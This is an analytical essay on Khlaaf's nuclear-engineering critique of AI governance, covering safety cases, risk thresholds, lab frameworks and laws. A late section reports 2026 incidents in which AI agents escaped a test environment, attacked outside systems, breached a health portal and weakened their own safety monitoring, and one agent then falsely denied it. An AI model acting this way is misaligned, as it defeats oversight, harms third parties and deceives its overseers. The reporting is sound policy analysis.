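Khlaaf goes too far in claiming that nuclear-level methods for the same hardware, software and data are "ready to be adopted any day". Seven months earlier, she had explained that many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in software do not apply to learned models. A lab could adopt the record-keeping and hazard analysis at once, but it would still lack those techniques for the learned model, which is the most important part of the system.

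### Bombs, inspectors and deterrence

Khlaaf compares AI with a nuclear power plant. Most of the public debate has been about nuclear weapons and the inspectors who try to stop their spread, so the usual objections to an "IAEA for AI" hardly apply to her proposal.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) agreed with Khlaaf that there was no hard evidence of existential risk and that talk of it distracted from known harms. They objected to inspection because software has no physical signature to detect, whereas a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can find minute traces of either. Open-source models make containment even harder. They preferred staged product approval, like the US Food and Drug Administration's process for medicines, and an international panel like the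 one that assesses climate science.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, rely more on economics and strategy. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot do without. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, since one Taiwanese company dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch supplier. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, rival manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. They also point out that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead.

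Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, start from that exception. In *A Cold War Model for AI*, published in TIME in March 2025, they note that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years before mutual assured destruction replaced it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Alexandr Wang, they named an AI counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would alarm its rivals, who would threaten to sabotage the project rather than give up power, and that fear of sabotage would then restrain everyone.

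This comparison depends on rivals being able to tell how far a project has got, not on a scarce material like uranium. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, while a state sabotaging an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, based on an estimate of its progress. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI's value rises gradually, there may be no obvious moment to act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and they argue for measures to stabilize the standoff. Their forecast is about how governments would behave, so it could be correct even if every safety method used in nuclear plants failed for AI.

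### The labs' proposals in 2026

Calls for regulation can serve the people who make them. A historian of the IAEA, writing for RWTH Aachen University, notes that President Eisenhower proposed the agency partly to legitimize nuclear technology despite its risks. Khlaaf suspects AI labs of a similar motive. Altman's change of tone gave further grounds for suspicion when, in May 2025, he asked Congress for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

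The labs' conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence. In October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would have put the burden of proof on the government, whereas nuclear licensing requires the operator to demonstrate that a reactor is safe before starting it. This is stronger evidence for Khlaaf's charge than anything in her 2023 essay, because a company that warns of catastrophe was itself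 promoting these terms.

After the proposals of November 30, it is no longer fair to claim that labs accept restraint only for hypothetical systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which is a response to a weakness in existing safeguards. Anthropic had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The training delay may achieve little. In a December response, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

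On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear licensing does. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Khlaaf's method suggests the further objection that an assessor cannot learn from a single score where people will use the model.

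Anthropic can end its own pause whenever it judges its filters good enough, whereas a nuclear operator needs the regulator's consent to change the terms of its license.

### Faster nuclear licensing for data centers

AI companies also want nuclear electricity. Sofia Guerra and Khlaaf cite requests for five to fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra has worked for decades with American, British and international nuclear regulators. AI Now Institute describes both women as proponents of nuclear energy, and they object only to how fast the companies want it.

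In May 2025 the White House ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the deadline applies even to designs without a safety record. An earlier order had placed the previously independent commission under the oversight of the president's budget office. The Energy Department also began a pilot program in which reactors can operate without a license from the commission.

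Their most technical objection concerns radiation. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model, in which

added cancer risk = constant × dose

The linear no-threshold model assumes that every dose of radiation carries some risk, and that halving the dose halves the risk. On this basis regulators require exposures to be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a rule closely related to ALARP. If radiation did no harm below some threshold, money spent on reducing doses further would be wasted. The White House called both the model and ALARA unscientific in its May order. Critics of the model argue that evidence of harm below 100 millisieverts is weak, and that cells repair some of the damage. (The usual limit for nuclear workers averages 20 millisieverts a year.) Guerra and Khlaaf accept that the risks of low doses are hard to estimate. But some studies have found higher risks than the model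 predicts, and no alternative is supported by robust human data, which is a good reason to keep the model as a default until there is a better one.

According to Guerra and Khlaaf, supporters of faster licensing say that ALARA has become a drive to minimize doses regardless of cost, and that companies adopt overcautious designs to win approval. In a proposal, Microsoft called licensing "the single biggest bottleneck" for new projects. Advocates of small modular reactors add that a smaller reactor would release less radiation in an accident, and that gravity and natural air circulation can cool it. Delay also causes harm if fossil-fuel plants run in the meantime.

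Guerra and Khlaaf would keep the ALARA standard, because it already weighs cost against benefit, and correct overcautious practice where it occurs. On small reactors, they warn that one event could disable several modules on the same site, as the loss of power disabled several reactors at Fukushima. They also cite a regulator's review of a NuScale design whose passive emergency cooling could dilute the boron that keeps the reactor shut down. Khlaaf nevertheless told Oeko-Institut that small reactors are by design safer than large ones. Her stronger point is that only a handful are running, so engineers have little operating experience to learn from.

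Guerra and Khlaaf are less convincing on who is responsible for the new rules. One of the White House's 2025 orders cites a global race in AI, and AI companies clearly want more electricity. But objections to the radiation model predate the data centers by decades, and the report does not show that AI companies asked anyone to abandon it.

### Using generative AI to write the license application

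Microsoft, the reactor maker Westinghouse and others propose using language models to draft licensing documents. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks an OpenAI model to describe an image from a plant's renewal application. Guerra and Khlaaf say that nobody qualified to work on a nuclear license would need to ask. Their main objection is that an operator who has a model write the safety case may end up with acceptable paperwork and little understanding of the plant's hazards. They argue that regulators require a safety case so that the people responsible for a plant work out its hazards and learn to control them, and that the document is a by-product of this work.

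Supporters answer that engineers would review and refine the drafts. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that people tend to trust a machine's output over other sources, which is known as automation bias. A reviewer could easily miss a subtly wrong dose limit in fluent text, and a check thorough enough to catch it might take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite NASA researchers who found no substantiated evidence that language models can produce sound arguments for a safety case.

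Their figures on accuracy and speed are out of date. They cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, and a 2025 experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. Sumner's port of Bun in 2026 shows how much faster programming with AI has become since then. They also contrast the models' scores with the "95–99 percent" reliability they say nuclear systems must have. The two percentages measure different things, and a safety function that worked on 95% to 99% of demands would reach only SIL 1, the lowest grade.

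The worry about review does not depend on those figures. As errors become rarer, reviewers have less reason to keep looking for them, but a single error may still affect how a plant is built.

A more accurate model would not solve the problem of secrecy either. Microsoft noted in its proposal that the tools need "real-time and project specific data". Because civil and military nuclear technology overlap, supplying this data could give AI companies export-controlled knowledge, and attackers might extract it from a model trained on it. An attacker could also corrupt the training data so that the model drafts a persuasive case for an unsafe plant. Running the model on an operator's own isolated computers would help with secrecy but would not remove corruption already in the model.

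Energy Department slides on AI in nuclear plants and licensing suggest a more ambitious plan. Khlaaf told the news site 404 Media, in remarks that the AI Now Institute republished, that the uses described in the slides include "the elimination of human intervention". That would remove the human reviewer that the supporters' answer relies on.

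## Risk thresholds, safety cases and the labs' safety frameworks, 2024 to 2026

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that policymakers worried so much about AI helping to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that they neglected the AI that militaries already used for surveillance and targeting. They warned that adversaries could exploit personal data in commercial models for the same purposes, and that putting such models into military systems gives attackers new ways to compromise those systems.

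In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West, a co-executive director of AI Now, accuse AI labs and AI safety organizations of deciding for themselves how much of this risk is acceptable. They argue that these groups use a supposed arms race with China and speculative extinction risks to justify lower standards than other dangerous technologies have to meet.

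### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person will bear. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act. Khlaaf and Myers West base their account of both on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that scientists can estimate a risk, but whether to accept it is a public decision because it depends on what people value. He thought it was a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts made that decision as well.

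Starr distinguished two scales for valuing harm. Suppose one machine disables one worker for a year, and another disables 365 workers for a day each. On the societal scale, the days add up, so the machines are equally bad. On the individual scale, each further day a worker is disabled is worse than the one before, so the first machine is worse. According to Starr, autocracies and military organizations rely too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies mix the two. Khlaaf and Myers West see the American push for military AI as a move toward the autocratic approach.

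Khlaaf and Myers West also give the modern definitions, which differ from the older ones. Individual risk is one person's annual chance of death, and societal risk is the chance of an accident that kills many people. A chemical plant beside a school and an identical plant beside a farmhouse impose the same individual risk on each neighbor, but the plant beside the school carries more societal risk. A democracy has good reason to limit societal risk in this sense, and human extinction would be the extreme case. They treat the two pairs of definitions as one distinction, which makes their charge of autocratic values harder to assess.

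Starr also proposed figures. Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, suggested an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the level of everyday risks that people normally accept. For designers he proposed a much lower target of 10⁻⁸, which he equated with 0.1 deaths a year per million people. The two versions of the target do not match:

10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 people = 0.01 deaths a year

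That is one death a century in a city of a million, whereas 0.1 would be one a decade. The mismatch was already in Starr's abstract, and Khlaaf and Myers West repeat it. Starr also described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. If that natural risk is one in a million a year, he meant 10⁻⁸ and the 0.1 is a mistake.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later set a goal that a plant should add less than a thousandth to the risks its neighbors already face. For early deaths within a mile of the site, this is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, according to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*. That is 200 times stricter than Starr's upper bound and 50 times looser than a target of 10⁻⁸. Engineers can turn such goals into design requirements. For example, American reactors of the current type essentially meet the related goal for cancer deaths if each has core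 damage less than once in 10,000 years.

In practice, engineers and companies proposed thresholds as well as supplying estimates. Starr did so, and a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists early proposals from the Atomic Industrial Forum, the Electric Power Research Institute and the General Atomic Company. The NRC issued its own policy statement in 1983. A company can therefore propose a threshold without taking the decision away from the public, as long as a public body can reject it. No public body has set tolerances for AI, which is the stronger part of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint.

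They want legislatures, courts and civil society to agree on tolerances, including how many deaths are acceptable, and concede that this can take years or decades. AI developers replace their models within months, so regulators would need interim limits, and could start with those that already apply in the sector where people use the system.

Some people propose average human performance as the risk threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their position has a drawback in work that people already do, such as driving, where keeping a human who drives worse than the AI also kills people. But an average doesn't show how failures are distributed. Every copy of a model has the same faults, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times.

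### Safety revisionism

Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for replacing established safety terms and methods with weaker ones. Some of their examples, such as treating alignment as safety, go back to Khlaaf's 2023 paper. Their new concern is that these terms can mislead a "duty holder", the military's name for an official responsible for managing a risk. An official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that the usual evidence exists, even if the developer did not intend to deceive anyone.

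They criticize Task Force Lima, which the US Defense Department created to work out how to evaluate large AI models for military use. The task force tested general capabilities, and the department then set up a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Under established military practice, testers verify that a system meets its safety specification and validate that it does its job in the field.

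Khlaaf and Myers West use Gaza as an example of what can go wrong without this. Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and the results could feed into other systems that recommend targets. An algorithm also estimated the number of civilians nearby from cell phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Errors build up when each step relies on the one before. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 73% of the time. A benchmark score for the language model alone would not measure this combined error.

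Their account of the political effects is less convincing. US Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the AI future would be won by building, including reliable power plants, and not "by hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West rightly answer that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. They blame Vance's attitude on the labs' misuse of the word "safety", but do not show that correct use would have improved his view of it.

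### The dispute over safety cases

In traditional practice, the threshold comes first, and the developer then uses the safety case to show that a system meets it in a stated use. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind reversed this order in an early version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which described "a robustness target set based on a safety case". A developer that derives the target from its own safety case can choose a target it already meets.

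They also object to the claims labs proposed to support. Anthropic's early policy, for example, proposed showing that models would not autonomously try to "strategically undermine our safety measures" or cause "large-scale catastrophe". Without a definition of catastrophe or a figure for its probability, an inspector cannot say what evidence would refute the claim.

Khlaaf and Myers West offer Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), the grades for how rarely a safety function may fail, as an example of a checkable threshold. These are hard to apply to misuse. A filter that misses 0.05% of dangerous requests would fall within SIL 3, but someone who sends 10,000 such requests can expect five answers and can then reuse whatever wording worked. The grade is meaningful for a tank's valve because normally no one is searching for ways to make the valve fail.

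The labs have since corrected some of these faults. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition makes the severity clear, but a risk threshold also needs a tolerated frequency. In September 2025 Google DeepMind said that before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels, it would review a safety case showing that the risks had been reduced to "manageable levels". Reviewing the safety case before release is the proper order, though DeepMind still decides what level of risk is manageable.

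Other researchers had already defended safety cases for advanced AI, though not in reply to this paper. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues asked developers to begin by defining the system, its setting and the outcomes they consider unacceptable. A developer could then argue, for example, that the model is unable to cause such an outcome. The Codex team reasoned the same way about weapons software in 2022. A capability evaluation can therefore support a safety case even when it isn't tied to one use, since a model that lacks a skill lacks it in every use. Once the model has the skill, the evaluation supports the case much less, because the outcome depends on who uses the model and what safeguards surround it. Khlaaf's demand for context applies here.

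In *Safety Cases at AISI* (2024), the UK AI Security Institute defined a safety case as an argument about a particular training or deployment context. Khlaaf also ties safety cases to a specific context. The institute planned to sketch cases for models more advanced than any that existed, partly to find out what evidence was missing. Such sketches are useful for research, but a duty holder who treated one as a finished case would make the mistake that Khlaaf and Myers West fear.

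The reply closest to Khlaaf's field came from Ibrahim Habli and other safety engineers in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), where BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They propose a safety case for the whole system, including the people and institutions around it, for both general-purpose and narrow models. It keeps the traditional attention to context and proportionate risk. Khlaaf and Myers West grant that this work tries to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but they object that it sets no concrete thresholds for models to meet and leaves "AI advisors" to decide what risk is acceptable.

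The lack of risk thresholds is a shortcoming, but Khlaaf and Myers West want the public to set them, so they cannot reasonably expect Habli and colleagues to supply the numbers. A method for safety cases only needs to allow for thresholds set by a regulator.

### Mathematics beyond the training data

Khlaaf and Myers West write that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution", meaning tasks unlike those in their training data. They conclude that such systems may fail in war, where new situations are common. AI systems have since solved previously unsolved mathematical problems. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, in fluid mechanics, according to *AI会杀死我们吗，为什么最懂的人现在最害怕？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The training data could not have contained the solution, so the claim is wrong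 as stated.

Their concern about reliability does not depend on such a strong claim. A mathematician can check a proof before relying on it and discard any number of failed attempts, but a soldier may have no chance to check a translation before acting on it. Success on new problems shows that a system can sometimes do something unfamiliar, but a safety case for targeting has to show how often the system fails.

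### The agent incidents of 2026

The 2025 paper also dismisses "the speculative ascription of autonomy" to AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a supposedly secure test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that the agents coordinated and called themselves a "collective". According to 虎嗅网, an independent investigation put their number at about 700 and found that they were trying to get high scores. Google announced in September that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May.

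In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

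A model undermining safety measures is therefore no longer hypothetical. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) argues that the reports justify fear and aggressive regulation. Others see ordinary engineering failures. In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh blames the Hugging Face attack on a chain of poor human decisions rather than a rogue AI. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at AI Now, likewise blames companies for not implementing standard cybersecurity protocols, according to AI Now Institute's *Press* page.

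The two readings are compatible. If a tank overflows because its valve was faulty, the rising liquid was still a hazard. Likewise, an agent that pursues a score by breaking into other systems is a hazard even when better containment would have stopped it. But the incidents complicate the usual calculation of accident frequency from demand rate and failure probability. An agent that looks for weaknesses places more demands on the safeguard and directs them at the points where it is most likely to fail. An engineer who measures the safeguard's failure rate on random inputs will therefore underestimate the risk. This supports Khlaaf's view that containment belongs in the assessment, but it also supports the labs' decision to test for autonomous behavior.

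### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

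METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So METR accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. An assessor of a safety case should be able to separate the two, and in this respect the exchange resembled established practice. But a conclusion that depends on limited capabilities, like the Codex team's weapons rating, can stop being true when a stronger model is released. The word "low" is also not a threshold, so METR and Anthropic would have had no agreed figure to settle a disagreement about it.

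### What the laws require

Developers of the most capable models now have legal duties in several places, including New York, Illinois and the EU. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws, and The Next Web reported on the EU's new enforcement powers in August 2026.

| Law | Start | Main duties or powers |
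|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
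| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law defines catastrophic risk, which addresses one of Khlaaf and Myers West's objections. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the law sets no tolerable probability, and developers describe their own capability thresholds. They must publish their method, but the law doesn't require a particular one, so a company can comply without searching systematically for hazards. Illinois also requires an outside audit. If the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework, a company that follows a weak one will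 pass.

EU rules come closer to hazard analysis. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and those that follow the voluntary Code of Practice must also justify their criteria for accepting a risk. Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as hiring, is closer still. It requires providers to identify risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to judge whether the remaining risk from each hazard is acceptable. Article 9 has most of the structure Khlaaf asks for, but it leaves the judgment to the provider. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses.

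### Extinction and the burden of proof

The incidents do not seem to have changed Khlaaf's view of extinction risk. In November 2026 WIRED included her among ten experts in *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot*. According to AI Now Institute's summary, she distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and pointed to the standards and methods of the existing field of risk assessment.

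Some people with no AI products to sell also fear that AI could cause human extinction. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving also wrote the UK institute's explanation of safety cases, so at least one prominent supporter of the method is not complacent about deploying AI.

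These are opinions rather than analyses of accident sequences, so Khlaaf can fairly call them unsubstantiated in an engineer's sense. But the thresholds she defends require a developer to show that the risk is below a limit, and a lack of proof that it is higher would not be enough. If AI killed everyone, each person's risk of dying that way would equal the chance of extinction. Starr's upper bound of 10⁻⁴ a year would then allow at most about a 0.1% chance of extinction per decade, and a society would probably want a stricter limit for an accident from which nobody could recover.
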